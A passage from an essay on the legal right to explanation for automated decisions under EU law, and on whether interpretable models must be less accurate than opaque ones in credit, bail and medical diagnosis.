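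No court has interpreted the GDPR as entitling an applicant to see the approval rates of different groups, so Ana could succeed on every legal point discussed so far and still not know how her lender treats the minority as a whole.

### What regulators have fined

German data protection authorities have fined two companies for failing to explain why their software refused credit card applications. In May 2023 the Berlin authority fined a bank 300,000 euros. A man with a regular high income and a good SCHUFA credit score had applied online for a credit card, and the bank's software rejected him. When he asked why, the bank described its scoring procedure in general terms and would not say what had counted against him. The authority held that the bank should have told him the data, the deciding factors and the criteria for refusal in his case, because he could not sensibly contest the decision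 without them. In September 2025 the Hamburg authority fined a financial company 492,000 euros for not properly answering several people with good credit who had asked why its software rejected their applications.

The Berlin decision came almost two years before the Court of Justice recognised a right to an explanation, and it required much the same thing. But fines of this size may cost a large bank less than redesigning a scoring system.

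The Dutch data protection authority imposed a far larger fine on Uber, 824,990,000 euros, for two breaches. According to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities, the Dutch authority found that Uber had let software make decisions that article 22 prohibits and had not informed drivers sufficiently, as article 13 requires. Neither breach was a refusal to explain a particular decision to a driver who asked.

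Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts when it flagged possible fraud or when customers' ratings were too low, and closed them permanently if the ratings stayed low. Suspended drivers earned nothing through Uber. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority found no human involvement in these decisions. In *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Sterling quotes an Uber spokesperson who called the fine disproportionate and said the company's policies include human reviews. Uber has appealed, so the courts may reduce or cancel the fine.

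In a separate case brought by drivers, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had already found in April 2023 that Uber's human reviews were little more than symbolic. Courts and regulators have thus been unwilling to treat a decision as outside article 22 when human involvement is only nominal. Wachter and colleagues had feared that such involvement might be enough to avoid the article.

The Uber case began in 2020, when a French human rights association filed a collective complaint for more than 170 drivers. Edwards and Veale had recommended complaints of this kind. The complaint succeeded, but the drivers waited six years for a decision. The authority issued it on 17 August 2026, after Uber had stopped the practice, and it concerned events between 2018 and 2022.

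### Credit decisions with a person involved

The GDPR's right to an explanation still applies only to decisions that software makes alone. Since 20 November 2026, the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, adopted in 2023, has filled part of this gap for borrowers. Its article 18(8) applies whenever a lender's creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, even if an employee reads the result and makes the decision.

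The consumer can then ask a person at the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her own view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. A lender that rejects her application must tell her if it based the assessment on automated processing.

For Ana this is better than the GDPR in two respects. Her lender cannot avoid giving an explanation by having an employee click "confirm", or even by having one examine her file. She also does not have to show that the score harmed her, so she could ask for an explanation after getting a loan on poor terms. But she must have applied for credit first, and it is again unclear how much detail an explanation of the "logic" must include.

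The directive covers most consumer loans but not mortgages, which have their own rules. The Hamburg research institute iff (2026) considers the directive's extension to loans below 200 euros the most important change in Germany. The German implementing law also took effect on 20 November. Many of these small loans are buy-now-pay-later offers, which a shop's software may approve or refuse in seconds. The directive probably wouldn't cover a plain phone contract such as CK's, because it involves no loan.

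The duty also falls on the lender, which raises the same problem as the *SCHUFA* case. A bank that bought a score can explain how much weight it gave the score, but it may not know how the bureau calculated it. The applicant may then need one explanation from the bank about its assessment and another, under a different law, from the bureau about its score.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives people a right to explanation that extends well beyond credit decisions. Article 86 applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from a "high-risk" AI system listed in the act's Annex III, which includes systems for hiring, school admissions, public benefits, credit scoring and policing. The annex also lists critical infrastructure systems, but article 86 excludes them. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she considers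 them harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

| | GDPR, articles 15 and 22 | Consumer Credit Directive, article 18(8) | AI Act, article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Anyone | Consumers who apply for credit | People affected by most Annex III systems |
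| Trigger | A significant decision by software alone | Any automated processing in a credit assessment | A significant decision based on a high-risk system's output, which the person considers harmful |
| Who must explain | Whoever makes the decision, including a bureau whose score decides the matter | The lender | The organisation using the system |
| What it must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied | The assessment, with the logic, risks and effects of the processing | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

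Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right to an explanation. It will therefore add little for most borrowers, and it matters most for job applicants, pupils and benefit claimants when a person makes the final decision. Ana's lender might also fall outside it, because lawyers can argue about whether a formula with three inputs is an AI system.

Even the parents in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal might have gained little from a right to an explanation, because the program only chose whom to check. To get an explanation of the program's role, a parent would have had to show either that being chosen for a check was itself a significant decision, or that officials had based the demand for repayment on the risk score. The officials could have answered that they based the demand on the paperwork.

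It is unclear whether anybody can yet use article 86. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. For the systems in Annex III, these duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* that the regulation did not change the start date of obligations it did not specifically address. The amended timetable, as reproduced in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, postpones the first three sections of the act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026.

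But lawmakers postponed the rule that makes the systems in Annex III "high-risk". If no system on the list is high-risk until December 2027, article 86 has nothing to apply to before then. A rejected job applicant could argue that article 86 identifies systems by their place on the list and so doesn't need the classification rule. The first reading seems better, because article 86 requires a system to be both high-risk and on the list. An employer could use that reading to refuse explanations until December 2027.

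The act also exempts most high-risk systems already in use before the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. Some people may therefore have to wait well beyond 2027.

### Proposals to loosen article 22

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a bill separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which left the GDPR unchanged. The bill needs the agreement of Parliament and the Council. It would rewrite article 22 as a list of cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed. The three cases would be the same as now, and people would keep the right to human intervention and to contest the result. The main change is that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Ana's lender would then no longer have to worry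 about the argument that its loan officers could process her application.

The United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR's rules after leaving the EU, has already gone further in relaxing them. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally lets organisations make significant decisions by software alone if the decisions don't rely on sensitive data such as ethnicity or health. Organisations must tell people about these decisions and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention.

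Another part of the Commission's proposal might affect explanations more than the new article 22 would. It would let companies refuse a request under article 15, or charge for it, if the person was abusing the right for purposes other than protecting her data. Ana wants an explanation partly to find out whether she has a discrimination claim, and her lender could argue that this is such a purpose. She could answer that the Court of Justice has linked the right to contesting decisions, and that checking whether a company uses her data lawfully includes checking whether it discriminates.

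## The objection that better systems should not be discarded for being unexplainable

The Court of Justice has held that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining a decision. A company that cannot explain its model may therefore have to replace it with one it can explain, even if the replacement makes more mistakes and people bear the consequences.

Suppose a hospital uses software to diagnose 10,000 patients. An opaque model gets 300 of them wrong, while the best model that doctors can follow gets 500 wrong. If the hospital insists on the explainable model, 200 more patients get a wrong diagnosis, and some of them may die. Probably few of those 200 would choose an explanation over a correct diagnosis. In other settings, the extra mistakes would include jailing defendants who would have turned up for trial and refusing loans to people who would have repaid them.

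Researchers dispute how often an explainable model has to be less accurate. But the objection requires only that this happen in some high-stakes cases.

### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has long accepted treatments nobody could explain. For nearly a century, doctors prescribed aspirin for pain without understanding how it works. They have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. They had good reason to use both because they had evidence that the drugs helped.

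London contrasts medicine with structural engineering. An engineer can explain why a bridge will hold because she has a fairly complete theory of loads and materials. Medical theories are much less complete. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, and half of those that reach phase III, the large trials before approval, fail there.

Some treatments based on convincing explanations have even harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because, in theory, removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. A series of trials showed that the theory was false. Researchers had to stop a trial of beta-carotene early because people at high risk of lung cancer who took it got cancer and died more often than those who did not.

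Doctors' judgement can be opaque too. When a patient differs from the people in the trials, a doctor adjusts the treatment from experience and may be unable to say exactly how. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" and concludes that careful testing matters more than explanation where causes are poorly understood.

London would require more than a good test score, however. He would have regulators approve each system for specific tasks, much as they approve a drug for specific conditions. Developers would have to test the system on several datasets and then compare it with ordinary care in trials that measure patients' health, and hospitals would have to keep checking it afterwards. Few lenders or benefits offices do anything like this testing, so they cannot simply rely on his argument.

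*We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) points out two ways in which software differs from aspirin. Aspirin always works by the same mechanism, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. Aspirin's mechanism is also a fact of nature, while an algorithm's depends on the people who build it. The comparison also leaves out discrimination. A patient has no reason to object to the chemical pathway by which a drug relieves her pain, but Ana may well object if her lender predicts her behaviour accurately by way of her ethnicity.

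### Trust based on reliability

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a theory of why a doctor can be justified in believing an algorithm's result without being able to trace how it was reached. They first argue that explanations do less to justify trust than people assume. Suppose a model diagnoses melanoma from a photograph of a mole, and a second program draws a heat map of the areas that influenced the diagnosis. If the doctor cannot follow how the second program works either, she has no better grounds for trusting the heat map than for trusting the diagnosis.

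This is a good argument against relying on after-the-fact explanations, but it does not apply to interpretable models, which need no second program to explain them. Durán and Jongsma add that all software is partly opaque, because programmers use tools that conceal details such as how the computer stores a number. Even a pocket calculator is opaque in this way, and it rarely matters to someone disputing a decision.

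They propose "computational reliabilism" in place of transparency. On this view, a doctor may believe a result if it comes from a process that usually gives correct results. Evidence that a process is reliable includes tests against known cases, results that hold up when conditions vary slightly, the record of similar systems, and the judgement of experts. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe the statistical reasoning behind tests against known cases. If the test set is large enough and resembles the cases the model is used on, the model's error rate in the test is a good estimate of its error rate in use, and nobody has to look inside the model to make this estimate.

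Durán and Jongsma accept that a justified belief does not settle what to do. A doctor can have good reason to believe that a patient has cancer and still need other reasons for giving her chemotherapy, such as how the patient weighs a longer life against the side effects. Véliz and colleagues reply that a program that recommends a treatment may already contain a judgement about how much pain an extra year of life is worth. If the program is opaque, neither doctor nor patient can find that judgement and disagree with it.

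### Decisions need reasons, but tools may not

Technology companies and international bodies have adopted principles that AI should be explainable. Robbins (2019) argues in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* that these principles wrongly tie the need for an explanation to the use of AI, when it depends on the decision's context and the harm it may do. A loan refusal needs an explanation whether a loan officer or a program made it, while sorting holiday photographs does not. A rule covering all AI would therefore burden many harmless uses for no benefit.

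This works well for the hospital. If an opaque program marks a spot on a scan and a biopsy confirms a tumour, the surgeon can justify operating by pointing to the biopsy. It helps Ana's lender less, because no similar test checks the score before the loan is refused.

The "catch" in Robbins's title is that an explanation helps only someone who already knows which considerations are acceptable for the decision. Robbins argues that anyone who knows this could write an ordinary program using those considerations and would not need machine learning, so demanding explainable AI would defeat the purpose of using AI.

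This second argument seems wrong about discrimination. Ana's lender can know that it should not count ethnicity, or a proxy for it, without knowing how much weight to give a missed payment relative to income. It could use machine learning to find the weights, and explanations to check whether the model relies on anything it should not.

### Whether people explain themselves any better

A loan officer who refuses an applicant can always give a reason, but it may not be what moved her. She may have disliked his unshaven face in the first few seconds and found fault with his accounts afterwards. People often misjudge their own motives and invent plausible reasons later, and nobody can inspect a brain to check. In 2019 John Zerilli and three co-authors used such evidence to argue that critics hold machines to a double standard. If society accepts such reasons from people, it should not reject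 a machine whose explanations are no worse.

They did not reject a right to explanation, but they thought an explanation should be the kind of short, practical reason people give one another, not an account of a system's inner workings. One of their targets was a 2018 report in which a House of Lords committee said regulators must be able to require more transparent AI in some fields, even if this made the AI less powerful and accurate.

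In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts that machines may be no more opaque than people but thinks their opacity is more dangerous. Human minds developed slowly, in similar environments, and go wrong in broadly familiar ways. AI systems differ in their data, design and goals, and change quickly. Someone who knows how loan officers discriminate may therefore be unprepared for the ways a program discriminates.

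Hill's argument is weaker for a fixed scoring model. Ana's lender could test its software on a million invented applications and would get the same answer each time it repeated one. Nobody could test a loan officer this way. But testers find only the errors they think to look for. A model might diagnose pneumonia from the hospital's label on an X-ray, and a tester who knew only how radiologists go wrong might never check for that.

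Zerilli and his co-authors also say little about why institutions ask for reasons that may be insincere. When a judge writes that she refused bail because the defendant had missed two earlier hearings, an appeal court can check whether he missed them and whether the law allows that ground. If the judge later releases someone with the same record, a lawyer can quote the earlier ruling. These checks work even if the judge's real motive was something else. An after-the-fact explanation of a model would allow such checks only if the organisation using the model had to stand by it in the same way.

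### Judges and a prediction model in New York

A 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues estimated the potential benefits of an opaque system. In New York, judges deciding on bail are supposed to consider only whether the defendant will return to court. The researchers trained boosted decision trees on records of people arrested in the city between 2008 and 2013 to predict who would fail to appear. The model used the charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age, but not ethnicity.

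Such a model is hard to compare with judges because nobody knows whether the people they jailed would have returned to court. Lenders have the same problem, and Ana's will never learn whether she would have repaid. The researchers partly got round the problem by using the differences between strict and lenient judges.

Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 out of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The court assigns cases more or less at random, so the two judges see similar people. The researchers can take the lenient judge's 90, whose behaviour after release they know, and have the model choose the 10 riskiest to jail. That leaves 80 people to compare with the strict judge's 80. The model has chosen better than the strict judge if fewer of its 80 fail to appear, which is what the study found.

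The Bureau of Justice Assistance, part of the US Justice Department, summarises the larger estimates from the 2017 working paper. With the same number of people in jail, the model could have reduced failures to appear by 24.7% and other crime by 11.1%. Alternatively, it could have reduced the number of people jailed before trial by 42% without any increase in failures to appear. If the second estimate is right, a rule against opaque models would have kept that 42% in jail.

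These figures come from a simulation, not from courts that used the model. They depend on the assumption that the people judges jailed would have behaved like released people with the same recorded characteristics. If judges noticed something in the courtroom that the records left out, the true gains are smaller. The comparison between strict and lenient judges depends much less on this assumption.

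In later research, the economist Ashesh Rambachan used a statistical analysis of decision outcomes to estimate that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes about the risk of misconduct, according to Courthouse News.

### Microsoft's diagnosis study

The gap between software and professionals has since become much larger in some tasks. On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a study of MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates language models to diagnose patients, in *Science*. It announced the study in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes the test, in which a doctor or an AI system starts with a short description of a patient, then asks questions and orders examinations step by step before settling on a diagnosis. The test counts correct diagnoses and estimates what the examinations would have cost.

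| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% correct | 36% with textbooks and online references, 22% without |
| More typical emergency department cases | 80% correct | 47% |

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports these figures and the study's conditions. Microsoft tested physicians working alone, not the teams of specialists who would handle many of the complex cases in a real hospital. The patients were simulated, so the study did not measure treatment or health. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston but has not given a start date.

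Even so, a lead of 33 percentage points on ordinary emergency cases is a strong reason not to insist that doctors diagnose alone. A hospital could also use the system and check some of its diagnoses. If the system suggests a rare infection, a doctor can often test for it, and the result will support or undermine the diagnosis regardless of how the system reached it. A bail judge has no comparable way to check a prediction about whether a defendant will return to court before deciding on release.

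Both studies compared software with people, so neither shows that opaque software beats explainable software. They support the objection most directly when it is made against a rule that would return decisions to doctors and judges.

### What happens when conditions change

A good test result is reliable only while new cases resemble those in the test. Véliz and colleagues imagine a model that rates how serious a patient's cancer is, and learns that people from one postcode tend to have severe cancers because of a toxic factory there. Five years later the factory has closed, but the model still rates patients from that postcode as severe cases, so some have operations they do not need. The error is hard to notice because a patient who has had a harmless tumour removed looks like one who has been cured of cancer.

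Such changes can be set against the opaque model's advantage in the hospital with 10,000 patients. Suppose that conditions change with probability p, and that the opaque model then makes 1,500 errors without anyone noticing. Doctors can see what has gone wrong with the explainable model, so they correct it and it stays at 500. The opaque model's expected number of errors is

300 × (1 − p) + 1,500 × p = 300 + 1,200p

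This equals 500 when p is 1/6. If such a change is more likely than that, the hospital should expect fewer errors from the explainable model, even though the opaque one did better in the test.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that no one notices the change. Suppose the hospital keeps checking diagnoses against later findings, discovers the problem after a third of the patients, and restores the opaque model to its old error rate. The expected number of errors falls to 300 + 400p, so the opaque model keeps its advantage until p reaches 1/2. If the hospital discovers and fixes the problem within the first sixth of the patients, the opaque model does at least as well even if a change is certain.

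The example also overstates the benefit of an explainable model. A doctor who reads the model will see that it uses the postcode, but she will correct it only if she knows that the factory has closed. She can at least check whether the postcode is still relevant, while a doctor with the opaque model may not know that it uses the postcode.

### Errors by which measure, and for whom

An error rate measures how often a model disagrees with the labels in its data, and those labels can measure the wrong thing. Huang and Grote mention models that use patients' health costs as a proxy for their health needs. If doctors spend less on one group of patients than on another that is just as ill, a model can predict costs very accurately and still underestimate the first group's needs. A more powerful model would not fix this and would probably learn the mistake more thoroughly.

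London discusses a similar problem in pneumonia care, where a neural network rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. They did die less often in the data, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. Using the scores to decide who could go home would have endangered them. London argues that the model was accurate about the risk of dying under normal care, and that the mistake would be using it to answer a different question. So the remedy is to test each model on the exact decision it will serve. That is right, but someone first has to notice that the questions differ, and a readable model can help them notice quickly by showing that it treats asthma as lowering the risk.

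A lower total can also hide who bears the errors. Suppose 1,000 of the hospital's 10,000 patients belong to an ethnic minority.

| | Errors among 1,000 minority patients | Errors among 9,000 majority patients | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque model | 150 (15%) | 150 (1.7%) | 300 |
| Explainable model | 50 (5%) | 450 (5%) | 500 |

The opaque model misdiagnoses 300 fewer majority patients than the explainable one, but 100 more minority patients. A hospital that looked only at total errors would choose it. Using the opaque model for the majority and the explainable one for the minority would produce the fewest errors, 200, but sorting patients by ethnicity might itself be direct discrimination. Publishing the error rates for each group would reveal the problem without explaining the model, but the hospital would still have to decide whether the trade-off was fair.

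Better predictions do not have to harm minorities. Kleinberg and his colleagues found that their model could reduce crime or jailing while reducing racial disparities among those jailed. They could check this only because they had data on each defendant's ethnicity.

### Why a sentence differs from a diagnosis

A diagnosis is right if the patient has the disease, no matter how the doctor or the software reached it. Lazar accepts some opaque systems in medicine partly because patients and doctors want the same thing. Patients can also usually refuse the treatment.

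Accurate prediction cannot by itself justify a prison sentence. Even if a program predicted perfectly who would commit another crime, a judge would still have to say what the defendant had done and why it deserved six years, because the sentence is supposed to be based on those reasons. The Wisconsin Supreme Court partly recognised this when it barred judges from using COMPAS risk scores to decide how long a sentence should be.

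When the law fixes the criteria for a public benefit, an official deciding a claim usually has nothing to predict. The decision is accurate if it applies the law correctly, and nobody can check that without knowing which rule and which facts the office used. An office may use predictions to choose whom to investigate, but even a very accurate prediction would not have justified the Dutch tax authority in reclaiming a year's benefit over a missing document.

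Bail lies somewhere in between. The judge has to predict, but the defendant is legally innocent. If she jails him by mistake, he never gets the chance to prove her wrong, whereas a misdiagnosed patient may find out when the treatment fails.

These differences do not mean that every public system must use an interpretable model. Huang and Grote hold that public institutions should justify their rules by principles that citizens share. A legislature could do that for an opaque bail model by choosing in public what the model predicts, which facts it may use and how much risk is too much. A defendant would know the policy and could correct his record, but he would not know why his own score was high. Whether that is enough depends partly on how much jailing the model avoids. *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics* (Cheon, 2025) treats explicability as a prima facie duty, which a weightier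 duty can override. Freeing 42 of every 100 people in jail before trial could plausibly be weighty enough, but a slightly more accurate credit score probably would not be.

### The choice between a person, a simpler model and a combination

The objection is hardest to answer when giving up an opaque model means going back to human judgment, because the institution may lose accuracy and gain only the reasons people give after the fact. If an interpretable model is available, the institution should compare the opaque model with that one, and the results for doctors and judges don't show how well the interpretable model would perform.

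Most hospitals and courts would use software alongside a person. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews the arguments on both sides in medicine. It finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act alone, but not against every medical tool that lacks an explanation. Karlan and Kugelberg's doubts about a general right to explanation also fit better with requirements for particular uses than with a ban.

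In the experiments that Buijsman cites, people with a good system sometimes decided worse than people without it or with a weaker one, so combining a person's judgement with accurate software does not automatically give the benefits of both. Véliz and colleagues worry that doctors may come to trust the software too much. They suggest that being able to retrace a recommendation might protect against this, but leave the question open. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make doctors and software more accurate together.

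The way software presents its results also affects decisions. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes research on bail in Kentucky, where judges saw predictions of a defendant's risk. When the state added bail recommendations, judges changed their decisions even though the predictions had stayed the same. To find out whether judges would jail fewer people with an opaque model than with an interpretable one, a court therefore has to test both models with judges using them.

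## Whether explainable models are less accurate

The hospital with 10,000 patients faced a hard choice only because its opaque model made 200 fewer mistakes than the best model its doctors could follow. The objection from better systems therefore depends on how often accuracy and interpretability conflict.

Cynthia Rudin thinks explainable models are seldom less accurate in high-stakes decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that a model must give up accuracy to be explainable. Her claim is mainly about structured data, meaning tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as income or number of arrests. She argues that when such data are well prepared, neural networks and boosted trees often do no better than short lists of rules. In her work on health care, criminal justice, electricity supply and credit,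 she had not found a high-stakes problem that needed a fully opaque model.

She also thinks that most comparisons are unfair to readable models because they hold the data fixed. She once helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records that included repair notes and cable accounts from the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. But reading the models exposed mistakes in the records and false assumptions about them, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. A lender that prepares its own data can benefit from this more easily than one that buys a finished score.

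### Many models that fit equally well

Rudin's explanation for this starts from the fact that very different models can fit the same data about equally well. Suppose Ana's lender has dropped the postcode band and is choosing between two formulas:

- Model A: 2 × income − 15 × missed payments, with approval at 60 points
- Model B: income + 5 × years in current job − 10 × missed payments, with approval at 40 points

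Ana earns 30,000 euros, has missed one payment and has been in her job for five years. She scores 45 under both formulas, so model A refuses her and model B approves her. The lender tests both on 1,000 past borrowers.

| Prediction | Borrowers |
|---|---|
| Both models right | 820 |
| Only model A right | 40 |
| Only model B right | 40 |
| Both models wrong | 100 |

Each model is right about 860 people, or 86%, but the two disagree about 80. The lender can't choose between them on accuracy, yet its choice decides whether Ana gets the loan. This is called predictive multiplicity, which means that several equally accurate models give the same person different results.

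Models that are almost equally accurate can give conflicting predictions for a large share of people. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) looked at models whose error was within one percentage point of the best. Across eight datasets, these models gave conflicting predictions for between 4% and 53% of people. In data on violent reoffending, the share was 72.9% for African-Americans and 37.2% for white people. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) finds that risk estimates can also differ substantially between models that perform almost equally well, and suggests that developers who discover this might reconsider using the model at all.

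Multiplicity is unwelcome news for Ana, and might give her an argument for reversing the refusal, but Rudin sees an opportunity in it. She calls the collection of good models the Rashomon set, a term that goes back to the statistician Leo Breiman. Formally, it contains every model f for which

L(f) ≤ L(best) + ε

where L is the error on the data and ε is the extra error that the user will tolerate. If this set is large and varied, Rudin argues, it probably contains a model that people can read.

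*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) shows that, under certain assumptions, a large set of accurate models can be expected to include a simple one. Suppose every complex model has a simple one within some distance δ. If all the models within δ of a particular complex model are accurate, its simple neighbour must be accurate too. The larger the set, the more room it has for complex models that meet this condition.

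The proof does not help anyone find the simple model, and its assumptions may not hold for a particular problem. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests running several very different algorithms on the data as a rough check. If they score about the same, the set is probably large.

*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) attributes large sets of about equally accurate models to noise in the outcomes. One of two borrowers with identical records may repay while the other does not, and a model that uses only the records cannot be right about both. A more complex model can then add little accuracy. But a photograph of a bird usually contains enough information to identify the species, so a complex model can keep improving after a simple one has stopped. If this is right, simple models should do best at predicting what people will do months or years later, which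 is what lenders and bail judges want to know.

### Pneumonia, credit and reoffending

The best-known evidence dates from 2015 to 2018. Rich Caruana and co-authors (2015) predicted which pneumonia patients would die using an additive model, which converts each input to a number using that input's own curve and adds the numbers up. Ana's original formula is the simplest kind, in which every curve is a straight line. Caruana's version also had terms for some pairs of inputs. According to the survey *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), such models performed about as well as opaque ones on this task and were easier to check and correct.

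The model treated asthma as lowering a patient's risk, the same misleading pattern that London discusses. A doctor can see this effect in an additive model and remove it, whereas in a neural network it would be spread over thousands of weights. But even after the doctor removes the effect of asthma, a related input, such as asthma medication, could carry the same pattern.

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build an opaque model of loan default and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues instead entered an interpretable additive model, which won a prize. She reports that interpretable models performed as well as opaque ones on FICO's data. She has an interest in this result, but later tests on credit data support it.

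Also in 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that a model with two inputs, a defendant's age and number of previous convictions, predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, the commercial program used in Eric Loomis's case. Rudin describes another model that did as well on data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years if the defendant is

- a man aged 18 to 20,
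- aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or
- of any age with more than three previous offences.

Anyone can see from this list that the model counts sex, and for whom. Loomis could not find that out about COMPAS.

However, COMPAS is a weak point of comparison because experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks it would be readable if its owner published it. The result shows that a secret model was no better than a simple one, and provides less evidence about the best that machine learning can do. But Rudin cites other studies in which standard machine learning and interpretable methods predicted reoffending about equally well.

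COMPAS also needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If staff enter each one wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake. These errors do not show up in a test on clean data, and a model with two or three inputs avoids most of them.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Opaque methods have improved since then. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 methods, including an additive model with pairwise terms, on 51 datasets selected by hand from 1,053. It scored predictions of yes-or-no outcomes by AUC. For loans, AUC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

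| Task | Linear model | Additive model | Best single method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity credit lines | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| Consumer credit (150,000 people) | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 |
| Credit card default | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.788 |
| Readmission of patients with diabetes | 0.648 | 0.665 | 0.672 |
| Whether a driver accepts a coupon | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.852 |
| Noise from a wing section (error, so lower is better) | 4.743 | 1.935 | 1.074 |

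On credit data, the additive model comes within 0.004 of the best method, a gap no larger than the typical variation between random splits of the same data. The linear model, which many people imagine when they hear "interpretable", does clearly worse. These scores come from combining several settings of each method, which makes an additive model harder to read. But on the three credit datasets, a single additive model with default settings scored at most 0.001 lower.

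The last two rows show real losses. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) explains that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends on many inputs acting together. For example, whether a driver accepts a coupon may depend on the combination of weather, time of day and who else is in the car. A model that adds up the effects of single inputs and pairs of inputs cannot fully represent this.

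Across all 51 datasets, the additive model ranked well below the leaders. Its rating implies that LightGBM, a program for building boosted trees, would beat it on about 80% of datasets. The ranking counts wins but not their size, so a method can rank low even if it usually loses by a small margin. The leaders have since moved further ahead and now include foundation models for tables, which are neural networks trained in advance on many tables so that they can make predictions on a new one straight away. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that the model's strongest version leads every method outside its own family by over 200 rating points, which implies that it would win at least three in four comparisons against any of them.

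Additive models have improved too. In *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues tested a new one on 300 datasets. It came 11th of 29 methods at predicting quantities and 7th of 32 at predicting categories. They then removed a region of the data from training and tested the model on that region alone. It lost less accuracy than LightGBM on 18 of 22 datasets, although two of them account for more than half of its average advantage.

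This test is only partial evidence of what happens when conditions change. The model was tested on new kinds of cases, but the old relationships still held in them. When a factory closes and its neighbours stop getting severe cancers, the relationship itself changes, and the test does not cover that.

A model of this kind can also be hard to read. With 24 inputs it has 276 pairs, each with its own chart. Dimitriadis and colleagues found that some of their curves bend sharply where there are no data, so a reader cannot tell whether the bend means anything. An institution that wants people to understand its model may have to drop some of these terms and perhaps lose some accuracy.

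Other comparisons have mixed results. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, collected results on 430 datasets from 143 papers and found that neither consistently performed better, though neural networks tended to do better with more data. Most of the networks were small by current standards. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.917 for an opaque model and 0.900 for an additive one, a larger gap than on any of the credit datasets.

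Sparse decision trees, which apply only a few tests, are easier to follow than additive models. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared them with other interpretable methods on 216 datasets. No method was consistently best at sorting cases into two classes. A poor score from one interpretable model therefore does not show that a problem needs an opaque one.

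### Images, speech and free text

Rudin's argument is strongest for data in tables. A single pixel in a photograph means nothing by itself, so a doctor could learn nothing from a list of pixel weights. For images, Rudin proposes building some interpretability into the neural network. One network she describes identifies birds by comparing parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, such as the bird's head with the head of a known clay-colored sparrow. It adds up the similarities to identify the bird, and is about as accurate as the ordinary network it was adapted from.

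These comparisons are part of the calculation, so they are better than a heat map drawn afterwards. But a neural network still computes how similar two heads are. A user can see that the model rated them as similar but may not be able to find out why, so she can follow only the last steps of the calculation.

No model that people can follow from input to output performs nearly as well as the best systems on speech, free text or open-ended conversation. MAI-DxO, the Microsoft system that outperformed physicians, uses language models to choose the next question for a patient, and nobody could replace them with a short list of rules. Banning opaque models would mean giving up most of what such systems can do.

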